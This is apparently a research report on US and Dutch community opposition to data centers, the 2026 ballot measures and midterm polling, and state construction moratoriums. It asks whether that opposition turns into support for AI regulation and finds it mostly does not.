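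The opponents included a nearby homeowners' association, several preservation groups and the Coalition to Protect Prince William County. They objected to buildings up to 100 feet tall beside a Civil War battlefield, and to the 14 substations and the high-voltage lines the project would need. They also feared for the water supply. Elena Schlossberg, the coalition's director, said in a radio interview, The Tech Report's *Support for data centres plummets in industry ‘capital’* (2026), that the site lay upstream of drinking water for a million people. The coalition already had a website and some expertise from a dispute that began in 2014 over a power line for an Amazon data center.

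The board approved the rezonings in December 2023 after a 27-hour meeting. Voters had already replaced Wheeler that year with a candidate who campaigned against unchecked data center growth, as Quartz (2026) reported. The American Battlefield Trust, the homeowners' association and local residents sued in January 2024. A judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed in March 2026. The county then stopped defending the project, and Compass pulled out. QTS, the last developer left, withdrew its appeal in July, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

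The courts ruled that the county had failed to give proper public notice. They did not decide whether data centers belonged beside the battlefield, so a willing board could have advertised a new hearing and voted again. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation argues that public opposition ended the project, because the new board would not have approved it a second time. Merritt's organization wanted the project stopped, but the board's later decisions support the argument. In July 2026 the board unanimously rejected another large plan, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). Money may have mattered too, since Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty over Virginia's tax exemption contributed to Compass's decision.

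### What the Virginia groups asked for next

The opponents widened their campaign to the state level long before they won. Schlossberg says they went to the state legislature every January from 2023 to ask for new laws, and that this lobbying led to JLARC's 2024 study of the industry. The Piedmont Environmental Council and other opponents also joined the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, a statewide alliance of more than 50 nonprofits, community groups and homeowners' associations. In February 2026, the council announced in *Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition in Richmond February 9th* (2026) that nearly 200 people would travel to the capital for the alliance's lobby day.

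The council's legislative agenda for that session, Piedmont Environmental Council's *2026 Data Center Reform Legislation*, has four aims. The council wants:

- state utility regulators to review proposed data centers, in addition to local boards;
- data center companies to stop passing the cost of their power equipment on to other customers;
- companies to disclose their energy use, water use and emissions;
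- the state to make companies reduce or offset the damage they do.

None of these, including the disclosure rules, would change how a company develops or uses AI.

In March 2026 the council also asked legislators to end or sharply limit the state's tax exemption. Piedmont Environmental Council's *General Assembly Budget Conferees Need to Invest in Quality of Life* (2026) proposed spending the $1.9 billion on water systems, transportation, schools, childcare and food security. Halper and colleagues reported that 67% of Virginia voters in the Washington Post poll also wanted to end the exemption, while 26% wanted to keep it.

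Some of the groups' language goes further than their requests. A Piedmont Environmental Council statement compared data center companies to the East India Company and called them "global tech tyrants." The statement used the comparison to attack subsidies and the loss of local control, though people who think of the companies in those terms might well support strict AI laws too.

### A leader who wants AI overseen, but later

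Schlossberg's interview is the most direct evidence from Virginia on whether opponents' concerns spread to AI. The interviewer asked whether people would still oppose data centers if companies solved the water, power and noise problems. Schlossberg replied that opponents had so far been able to focus only on physical effects, but that society was changing too. She mentioned children, government, graduates who can't find jobs and the difficulty of knowing what is real, and asked "who's going to do the oversight on the social manifestation" of the technology.

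Schlossberg said she could not answer the larger question until communities had dealt with the physical effects, and expected that dealing with those would slow everything else down. She did not propose an AI law. On this view, limiting data centers' use of electricity or farmland indirectly limits AI. An opponent who reasons this way could care a great deal about AI and still work only on taxes and transmission lines in every legislative session.

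Schlossberg also dismissed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, the federal bill that links construction limits to AI legislation. She appreciated the attention it brought but said it would not pass and preferred bills that could. She wanted Congress to hold a hearing on proposals by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which she accused of overriding the states. Her objection to the bill was tactical, so it doesn't show what she thinks of the AI legislation it calls for.

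It is hard to tell whether the dispute gave Schlossberg these views. She had fought data center infrastructure since 2014, years before most people had used an AI chatbot, so dislike of chatbots can't have started her opposition. But millions of people who have never been to a zoning hearing also worry about AI's effect on children and jobs. She may have come to distrust technology companies through the dispute and picked up the specific worries from the news.

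### Tucson, Arizona

Opponents of Project Blue in Tucson won their most important vote but didn't stop the project. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned to build a data center complex on 290 acres of county land. In its fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025), the City of Tucson promised more than $3.6 billion in economic development and a major extension of the city's recycled water system at Beale's expense. The city described the project as "water positive," meaning Beale would pay to replace all the water the project used.

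The Pima County Board of Supervisors approved the land sale and the rezoning 3 to 2 in June 2025. Opponents then formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition, whose slogan is "Not one drop." They had seven weeks before the city council decided whether to annex the site. Annexation would have given Beale access to city water. The coalition organized quickly because many people in Tucson had organized before. AZ Luminaria (2025) traced the coalition's support to environmental activism and to earlier local campaigns, including one against a new jail.

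Water was the main concern, but secrecy made people angrier. City and county officials had signed non-disclosure agreements up to three years earlier, according to the coalition's account in Nonprofit Quarterly. The coalition also objected to Amazon because it believed the company's cloud business was helping federal immigration authorities with surveillance and deportation. That objection was to how the computers would be used, so it would have applied to an Amazon data center anywhere.

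The city council unanimously rejected annexation in August 2025. A Beale executive had told county supervisors that the company would not complete the land purchase without annexation. The company went ahead anyway, with the county's support and an electricity contract that state regulators approved. "But Beale lied," Vivek Bharathan, an organizer with the coalition, told AZ Luminaria. Beale now says it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The owner of the site's wells has permits to pump 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, roughly what a few hundred homes use.

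In January 2026 the coalition sued Pima County, alleging that officials had hidden the project's purpose behind invented plans for the land (Deseret News, 2026). Anger over secrecy thus led to a lawsuit about open meetings and public records rules, which apply to local governments and not to AI companies.

By November, Pima County had a temporary moratorium and was drafting permanent rules for data centers. The No Desert Data Center Coalition wanted a full ban. Failing that, its post *There is Time to Fix Pima County’s Proposed Zoning Ordinance* asked supervisors to let the county revoke permits and to scale fines to the value of the data center's owner. It also asked for independent monitoring, continuous noise measurement and a ban on backup generators that burn fossil fuels. The post does not mention rules on AI systems.

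The coalition also carried its concerns about accountability and surveillance beyond data centers, into elections and immigration enforcement. In February 2026 it asked supporters to back county proposals to keep immigration agents off county property and stop law enforcement officers from wearing masks. In April it urged them to oppose a state bill that would let people who run referendum campaigns withdraw their petitions after submitting them. A law limiting government use of AI for surveillance would fit this agenda, but the coalition's posts about surveillance focused on local policing.

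Beale has also proposed a large data center in nearby Marana, and disputes have reached Sahuarita and Cochise County. On August 31, 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, called for a statewide moratorium. *A golden goose and a gold rush* (Ferguson, 2026) attributed the call largely to expected cuts in the state's share of the Colorado River. *Data center opposition is about gaining some control* (Steller, 2026), a newspaper column, argued that Mayes was expressing people's wish for some control. That wish could extend to AI, since few people feel they had any say in its arrival. So far, Arizona officials have mostly responded to that wish with limits on land and water.

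### Port Washington, Wisconsin

Port Washington is a small city on Lake Michigan where the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. City leaders approved it in 2025, expecting thousands of construction jobs, some permanent ones and eventually a much larger tax base. Great Lakes Neighbors United led the opposition, which focused on electricity, water, farmland and how quickly the city had made the deal.

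In April 2026, the city's voters approved a measure that requires the city to get their approval before it creates a tax incremental district costing $10 million or more. Lord (2026), in *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*, described the result too broadly as a ban on future data centers.

A tax incremental district lets a city use future property taxes to pay for development. If a developer builds a $1 billion data center on farmland worth $5 million, the schools, county and city keep collecting tax on the original $5 million. Tax on the other $995 million goes toward roads, pipes and other project costs until they are paid off, and only then to the ordinary budgets. Residents may reasonably want a say, because the arrangement can last for many years.

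The measure did not stop the OpenAI and Oracle campus, which the city had already approved. Developers can still build data centers in Port Washington without such a district, and voters can approve a district if they like the project. The measure also applies to factories and apartment buildings. It gave opponents more control over public money but did not address AI law.

President Trump supported the project, and Lord describes the region as one that votes for him. If most residents had taken their cue from the president, the measure would probably have failed. But a Trump supporter could vote to gain a say over tax districts without opposing data centers or AI.

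Residents also knew that the customer was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so secrecy can't explain why they didn't connect the building with AI. The same was true in Saline Township, Michigan, where Lord reports that residents' main fear about an OpenAI and Oracle project was higher utility prices.

### Memphis, Tennessee

Memphis is probably the best place to test that conclusion, because its data center belongs to one of the best-known AI companies. In June 2024, the local chamber of commerce announced that Elon Musk's xAI would build a supercomputer called Colossus in an empty appliance factory in southwest Memphis. It started operating within months. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in a part of the city that already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power plant.

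Most of the dispute was about how xAI powered the computers. The company needed electricity before the grid could supply enough, so it brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted as many as 35 in aerial photographs in 2025. Turbines emit formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. xAI had no air permit, and the company and county officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't yet need one. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15.

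The city could expect more tax revenue from the site, and its council agreed to reserve a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles. The company also promised a wastewater recycling plant so it would draw less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. These offers did little for residents who mainly complained about air quality.

Memphis Community Against Pollution led much of the opposition. It started in 2020 as a campaign against a planned oil pipeline through the same neighborhoods, and the pipeline companies dropped the plan in 2021. Like the groups in Tucson and Prince William, it had experience from an earlier dispute unrelated to AI. The NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act, and local groups appealed the permit. The dispute spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, when xAI put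 more turbines there to power a second data center.

xAI also faced separate demands for AI regulation. In January 2026, regulators in Britain and California opened investigations after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. The legal cases in Memphis were about air permits, and the officials investigating Grok had no role in the turbine dispute. Still, a resident could easily have linked the two, since xAI was responsible for both the turbines and the chatbot.

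The law may explain some of this separation. A group can challenge an air permit under rules that have existed for decades, and a judge can order a company to switch off a turbine. No comparable procedure lets neighbors challenge how a company trains a chatbot. Groups with limited money will tend to use existing laws, whatever else their members want. One of the Memphis group's founders, state representative Justin J. Pearson, announced a run for Congress in October 2025. If elected, he could vote on AI laws, an opportunity that leaders of local disputes seldom get.

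### Places that wanted a data center

Many people in Jay, Maine, wanted a data center because the town's paper mill had closed in 2023, three years after an explosion destroyed part of it. A developer later proposed building a data center on the site at a cost of about $550 million. Even a hundred permanent jobs would be significant for the town, and the buildings would add to a tax base that the mill had once supported.

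The main threat to the project came from the state. In April 2026, legislators passed a bill to impose a moratorium until fall 2027 on new data centers that draw more than 20 MW, and supporters of the Jay project failed to get an exemption. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, citing the project and its strong local support.

There is no obvious record of Jay's officials or residents speaking against AI rules, though economic dependence might be expected to turn the town against them. They did oppose a limit on construction, which would have stopped the project directly. An AI law like California's would matter to Jay only if it led an AI company to need less computing or build elsewhere.

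It may also be too early for this test in the town, since its data center is only a proposal. Abilene, Texas, where the first Stargate buildings opened in 2025, would be a better place to look for resistance to AI rules. But local governments there granted large property tax abatements to attract the campus, so residents may depend on its taxes less than expected for its size.

Places with fierce disputes also have residents who support data centers. The Pageland Lane landowners wanted to sell, and Wheeler kept defending the Digital Gateway after losing office. In Loudoun County, retiree David Spahr told Halper and colleagues that data centers kept taxes down while home values rose, and called the effect "generally positive." These supporters talked about land, taxes and jobs, and none of them cited the benefits of data centers as a reason not to regulate AI. Supporters therefore seem to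 separate data centers from AI regulation, much as opponents do.

### A case where opponents did connect them

A dispute near Ypsilanti, Michigan, shows how a local campaign can become part of a campaign about AI. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a data center there that would be used for nuclear weapons research. In *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, published by In These Times, Stephanie Jordan, who opposes the project, and Mary Armas, a high school student, connect data centers with AI in schools, lost jobs, chatbots that harm young people and surveillance technology used for deportations.

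The article objects to how a few large companies are developing AI, and says this objection does not come from fear of AI itself. It calls on politicians to refuse the companies' money and help local governments resist them. At a protest in August 2026, Ypsilanti residents chanted that they didn't want the data center "anywhere," which is the opposite of a NIMBY position.

Jordan and Armas joined the campaign for different reasons. Jordan was fighting a data center near home, while Armas, who marched in New Jersey, was worried about classrooms and friends' mental health. Neither had to change their mind for the two causes to join, since they had a common opponent and had found it useful to work together. Some national groups encourage such alliances. The AI Now Institute, for example, argues in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* that the two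 kinds of regulation go "hand in hand."

A joint campaign can grow even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. If people who oppose data centers and people who want AI regulation start attending the same rallies, the crowd will appear to support both causes. To detect any spillover, a researcher would have to ask people at the rally what they thought of AI law before they joined the campaign.

### The Netherlands before ChatGPT

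Dutch disputes followed a similar pattern. *The Shape of the Cloud* (Rone, 2024) examines resistance to very large data centers in the province of North Holland, where people objected to the use of electricity, water and farmland and to how officials had made the decisions. In Zeewolde, in a neighboring province, the council approved a Meta data center in December 2021, a local party that opposed it won the next election, and Meta dropped the plan in July 2022. The national government paused approvals of the largest data centers in February 2022 and later restricted where companies could build them. These were planning rules, and the European Union was negotiating its AI law separately. Dutch residents raised most of the objections now common in America before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before many people had strong opinions about AI, so a fierce dispute doesn't require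 hostility to AI. Such hostility could still make today's disputes more common or more bitter.

### What five cases can show

These disputes became well known because they were large, bitter or unusual. Most of the more than 800 opposition groups in the United States have attracted far less attention. Groups that win national coverage probably have more money, more experienced leaders and better connections to other campaigns, so they should be more likely than most to take up new issues, including AI. They mostly kept to data centers, which suggests that smaller groups rarely campaign for AI regulation either. Many small groups probably disband once a project is approved or withdrawn, and reporters seldom cover this.

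A group's requests are also a poor guide to what its members think. The Virginia coalition has to find positions that more than 50 organizations can accept, and a homeowners' association and a battlefield charity may agree only about power lines. Its leaders could leave AI off the agenda because members disagree about it, or because they all agree but see no chance of passing a law. A member who wants AI regulation might also pursue it through a church, a union or a parents' group. These groups did not organize around AI, but many of their members could still have come to support regulating it.

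Public records could help separate these possibilities. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI systems in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Researchers could compare the names of people who testified on that bill, or on later ones, with the names of people who spoke at the 27-hour meeting on the Digital Gateway. They should expect few matches, since hardly anyone testifies on any bill. But if people who spoke at the meeting were more likely to testify than similar people from a county with less conflict over data centers, and had not been active on technology issues before, that would be good evidence of spillover.

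| Place | What the community was offered | Main objections | Outcome | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William County, Virginia | Billions in investment and a larger commercial tax base | Battlefield, drinking water, power lines | Courts voided the rezonings; developers gave up in 2026 | Joined a state campaign on data center oversight, costs and tax breaks; one leader also wants AI's social effects overseen |
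| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion project and a recycled water system | Water, secrecy, Amazon's links to immigration enforcement | City refused annexation; construction went ahead | Sued the county, sought strict local rules or a ban, and took up elections and immigration enforcement |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Jobs and a larger future tax base | Electricity, water, farmland, speed of the deal | City approved the campus | Won a public vote on future large tax incremental districts |
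| Memphis, Tennessee | Tax revenue, partly reserved for nearby neighborhoods, and a wastewater plant | Air pollution from gas turbines | Data center opened in 2024; county permitted 15 turbines in 2025 | Challenged air permits and followed the turbines into Mississippi |
| Jay, Maine | Jobs and taxes to replace a closed mill | Little prominent local opposition | Governor's veto removed the immediate threat | Supporters had sought an exemption from the construction limit; no clear campaign against AI rules |

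## Ballot measures and the 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted to restrict them won 46. Democrats won large victories the same day, and several of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centers. The local results leave little doubt that these communities wanted fewer data centers or more control over them. It is less clear whether the issue changed votes for Congress and governor. None of the 47 measures dealt with rules on AI systems.

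### What voters decided

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that voters who favored restricting data centers cast about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Their median share across measures was about 77%. The figures come from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that Lundry, a pollster, built. Because a yes vote blocked data centers in some towns and allowed them in others, the tracker sorts every answer into "restrict" or "allow."

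In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings, in which a yes vote meant allowing the data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned the rezonings, with about 80% voting no on each. Another developer would therefore have to start the rezoning process again. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar majority overturned the village's deal with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant.

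Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a yes vote meant allowing or supporting data centers, and approved 33 of the 34 in which it meant restricting them. They were evidently responding to what the measures would do, not just voting yes or no out of habit.

Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that, by the count of Ballotpedia, an election reference site, the side favoring restrictions won 40 of 41 measures. Most of the difference between this count and Lundry's seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counted seven pauses on construction and Bonatesta counted three. In both counts, the side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters had also backed limits in all six local measures held earlier in 2026.

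Many of the measures have legal force. Bonatesta lists five full bans and 12 partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centers. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer will need voters' approval to spend more than $450 million on one proposed data center site. Nine of the measures Bonatesta counted were advisory, so officials may ignore the results.

### From advisory votes to procedural rules

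| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and other pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions | 1 | 87% |

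Lundry explains this pattern by saying that voters readily reject a data center they can picture but are divided over procedural measures. In Grove City, Ohio, a measure requiring a public vote on very large developments passed with only 55% of the vote. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, a company planned a data center at an old power plant, and residents could have a say only if the township adopted zoning. The zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots, a margin of about 40 votes. The financial measure, in Perry, Ohio, explicitly names hyperscale data centers and requires their developers to post a bond before receiving certain tax breaks.

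The Harwood measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. About 75% of 430 voters rejected it. Some may have wanted a data center, but others may have disliked adding a step for every large employer, so the result isn't clear evidence that Harwood welcomes data centers. The other four procedural measures averaged 57% support, still well below the other types of measures.

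Lundry also found that the restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. The words themselves may have mattered little. Five of those nine were the procedural measures, so the average for the other four must have been:

(9 × 64% − 5 × 51%) / 4 ≈ 80%

That is slightly higher than the average for measures that used the words. These four may be Wilmington's rezonings, where everybody knew what the land was for.

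Different places voted on different types of measure, which makes the smaller gaps in the table hard to interpret. All seven pauses were in Maine, for example, and most of the advisory votes were in Illinois. An advisory vote also lets residents object without the town risking a lawsuit or losing a data center's tax revenue. The drop to 51% for procedural rules is large enough to take more seriously, though it comes from only five measures.

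That drop could matter for AI regulation because many AI laws, including California's, are procedural. Voters who would reject a data center four to one might be less enthusiastic about a reporting requirement. But most Americans tell pollsters they want more AI regulation, and a measure that named AI companies could do much better than one about industrial projects in general.

### Communities that had already organized

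Most towns never held a vote on data centers. Those that did usually had a project to fight or residents willing to organize, as in Wilmington, where opponents had spent months on the issue and knew which neighbors agreed with them. The 260,000 votes also came from a small part of the electorate, since about 4.6 million people voted in Ohio's Senate race alone.

Even so, the results were close to national opinion. The NBC News and CBS News exit polls both found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community, and the Associated Press (AP) Voter Poll found about three-quarters, according to Lundry. NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll before, so their identical figures may come from the same interviews. If 76% of voters nationally were opposed, a 73% vote for restrictions does not suggest that these towns were unusually hostile to data centers.

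People can oppose a data center without supporting a ban, however. In Clark and colleagues' March survey, 52% of Americans supported some kind of ban, but in November, bans on data centers of any size averaged 78% of the vote. Some of that difference must come from growing opposition since March, and undecided people may have followed their neighbors. Local campaigns probably helped too, but it's impossible to tell from the vote totals how much each factor contributed.

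Party mattered less than it does on most issues. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, found little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Republicans who voted for a ban can't have been taking their position from President Trump.

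### How much the issue mattered in other races

Pollsters produced very different figures for how much data centers mattered in the election, largely because they asked different questions.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How important were AI and data centers to your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centers? | About 25% crucial |
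| TrueDot | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers |
| NBC News October poll | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. The first three results come from Lundry, the fourth from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the last from Mills.

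The results of the two Election Day polls are more similar than they seem. NBC's 56% combines the 23% who called AI and data centers crucial with the 33% who called them a major factor, and the 23% is close to AP's figure for the same answer.

Voters in NBC's poll could also rate many issues as important. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. In the AP poll, voters had to choose one top issue for the country, and about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Someone angry about their electricity bill could call data centers a major factor and still name the economy as the top issue.

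Lundry describes the NBC question as covering AI and data centers together. If so, a voter worried about losing a job to automation could have called the subject crucial without caring where companies build data centers. Reason says the question was about "AI data centers," which would make it narrower.

### A 24-point difference from wording

The polling firm TrueDot tested how much the wording of such questions matters in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters on October 29, randomly split into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. It then asked only those voters how much.

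Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two wordings, so the wording probably caused the 24-point gap. With about 976 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap is roughly 4 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The direct question is worded as if the issue had some influence, and people who dislike data centers may answer "some" just to express that dislike. The two-step version makes it easy for them to say no, but it might miss people whom the issue influenced only slightly.

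NBC's question resembles TrueDot's direct version, and the two produced almost the same figure. If voters in the exit poll behaved like TrueDot's respondents, asking a yes-or-no question first would have lowered NBC's 56% considerably.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in showing that data centers lose politicians few votes. That interest may have affected which results became public, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between two random halves of the sample. The 3% figure doesn't depend on OpenAI's funding either, because NBC found the same share in October with a similar question.

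Even 33% overestimates how many people changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who liked the Democratic candidate's stand on data centers could truthfully report being influenced by it, but would have voted for that candidate anyway.

### The case for a backlash

Many commentators saw the election as a rejection of data centers. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, ranked dislike of them above every other lesson of the Democratic victory. Ohio best supports that view. Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads there calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. In August, a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Ohio also had 21 of the 47 local measures, and an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction,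 according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

In Texas, Democrats James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa won the races for senator and governor after making data centers part of their campaigns. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, which includes Vineland, where residents had protested a data center.

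The size of each victory gives a rough idea of how many minds data centers would have had to change. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the share of voters who must switch to cancel out a lead is:

lead / (2 × total votes)

With nearly all votes counted, Brown led Husted by about 223,000 votes out of 4.6 million, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Data centers would have decided the race if they moved about 2.4% of voters from Husted to Brown. Talarico led by about 1.2 million votes out of 9.8 million, so data centers would have had to move 6.2% of voters to him to decide that race. If data centers instead brought out Democrats who would have stayed home, deciding either race would have taken about twice as many voters.

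A shift of 2.4% in Ohio is plausible, given how many voters said the issue influenced them. The Texas figure would be hard to reach because only a few percent of voters nationally called data centers their top issue, though opposition in Texas may have been stronger than average. These calculations show only how large an effect would have to be, and nobody appears to have measured the actual effect.

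Although Reason argues that 2026 was a data center election, it found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It suggests that Democrats had less of an advantage because candidates in both parties had turned against data centers. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Republican Greg Abbott and Democrat Josh Shapiro, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Candidates may also have turned to the issue because they were in difficult races, which would make the ads look less effective than they were.

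Researchers could get closer to an answer by repeating Stokes's Ontario wind study, this time measuring how proposed data centers affect the Republican vote. The new study could still miss part of the effect if voters across a state blamed data centers for their power bills.

### The case for living costs

Lundry argues that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of it voters could see and vote against. Residents of Wilmington, for example, could vote down a rezoning, though they had no such vote on grocery prices. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, about three-quarters of Texas voters said they would expect to pay more for power if a data center opened nearby.

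The breadth of the Democratic victory also suggests national causes. Aronoff reports that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by November 6. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, notes that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party all pointed to a Democratic win. Voters blamed Trump's economic policies for inflation, according to the Associated Press' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

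This is the better explanation of the national result, but it doesn't rule out a decisive effect in a close race such as Ohio's. The two accounts overlap, because a voter who opposes data centers over electricity costs fits both. The difference between them matters for AI policy because winners who owe their seats to anger over electricity bills have more reason to change electricity rates and tax breaks than AI law.

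Some of the anger was about a lack of control more than money. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said their vote was affected by a feeling that politicians weren't listening, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the panel Mills covered that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

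Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Some participants wondered whether data centers would help companies watch them. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes. Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can evidently want action against an industry without basing their vote on it. It is unclear from the question whether they wanted safety tests for AI models, higher taxes or fewer data centers.

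### What the winners had promised

The winners' best-known promises were about data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Talarico called for an end to Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers, and Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's incoming agriculture commissioner wanted to help communities fight projects. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania ad by Democrat Paige Cognetti against Representative Rob Bresnahan that compared data centers to earlier industries that had left residents with a mess to clean up.

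None of these promises would change how a company tests or sells an AI model, or commit a winner to vote either way on an AI bill. The candidates may have had positions on AI law that attracted less attention, but accounts of their campaigns attribute the message to voters' response to data centers.

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts nevertheless argue that the midterm result gives Democrats an electoral reason to pursue AI regulation. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they suggest that Republicans suffered for their ties to an unpopular AI industry. Their main evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a local data center, including 52% of Republicans. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality of life. The survey supports their claim that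 opposition crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence that voters would reward a party for AI laws. Boudreau found in September that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home, so at least a quarter of MAGA supporters must want AI development to continue without supporting a data center nearby. A Republican who represents these voters could fight a local project and still oppose a pause on AI.

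## State moratoriums and state AI laws

State legislatures can both restrict data centers and regulate AI, so if local disputes affect AI law, the effect should be visible there. In 2026, Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium that the governor vetoed, and the governors of New York and Texas each ordered a pause. These measures deal with power, water, land and cost, and none sets rules for AI systems. The best-known state AI laws predate the 2026 peak in local opposition.

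### What the pauses stop

| Measure | Smallest project covered | What it stops | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | 20 MW | All state and local approvals | Until November 1, 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April 2026 |
| New York executive order | 50 MW | Some state environmental permits | Until the state finishes an impact study | Took effect July 14, 2026 |
| New York bill | 20 MW | State permits | One year | Passed in June; governor undecided in late October |
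| Texas directive | 75 MW | Permission to start drawing power from the grid | Until an audit ends | Began August 3, 2026; audit reports due December 10 |

Maine's bill and New York's order would stop a 60 MW project, but the Texas pause would not. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit* (2026) reports that legislators or officials in at least 15 states have introduced or considered similar limits, and describes the shift as bipartisan.

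### Maine's bill and the Jay project

The bill, as set out in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for about 18 months. It had no exemptions. Because it applied to towns, the town of Jay could not have approved the data center at its old paper mill.

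The bill defined a data center by its equipment for processing, storing and transmitting information, whether or not the equipment ran AI. It set up a council to study electricity demand, ways to protect other customers from higher bills, environmental effects and advice for towns. The council was also to consider data-sharing requirements, including the use of non-disclosure agreements. The complaint about secrecy that residents raise at many hearings had therefore reached the legislature. But the council was to identify information about power, water and operations, not about AI models.

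The House passed the bill by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, the Sun Journal reported. Democrats supported it almost unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with the same number of members voting, supporters would need 15 more votes in the House and two more in the Senate.

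Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill but agreed with most of it. In her veto letter (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and promised to set up a study commission by executive order. She objected that legislators had not exempted the project in Jay, which was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She would have signed the bill with that exemption. Mills mentions AI once in the letter, as a technology whose spread makes planning for data centers more urgent.

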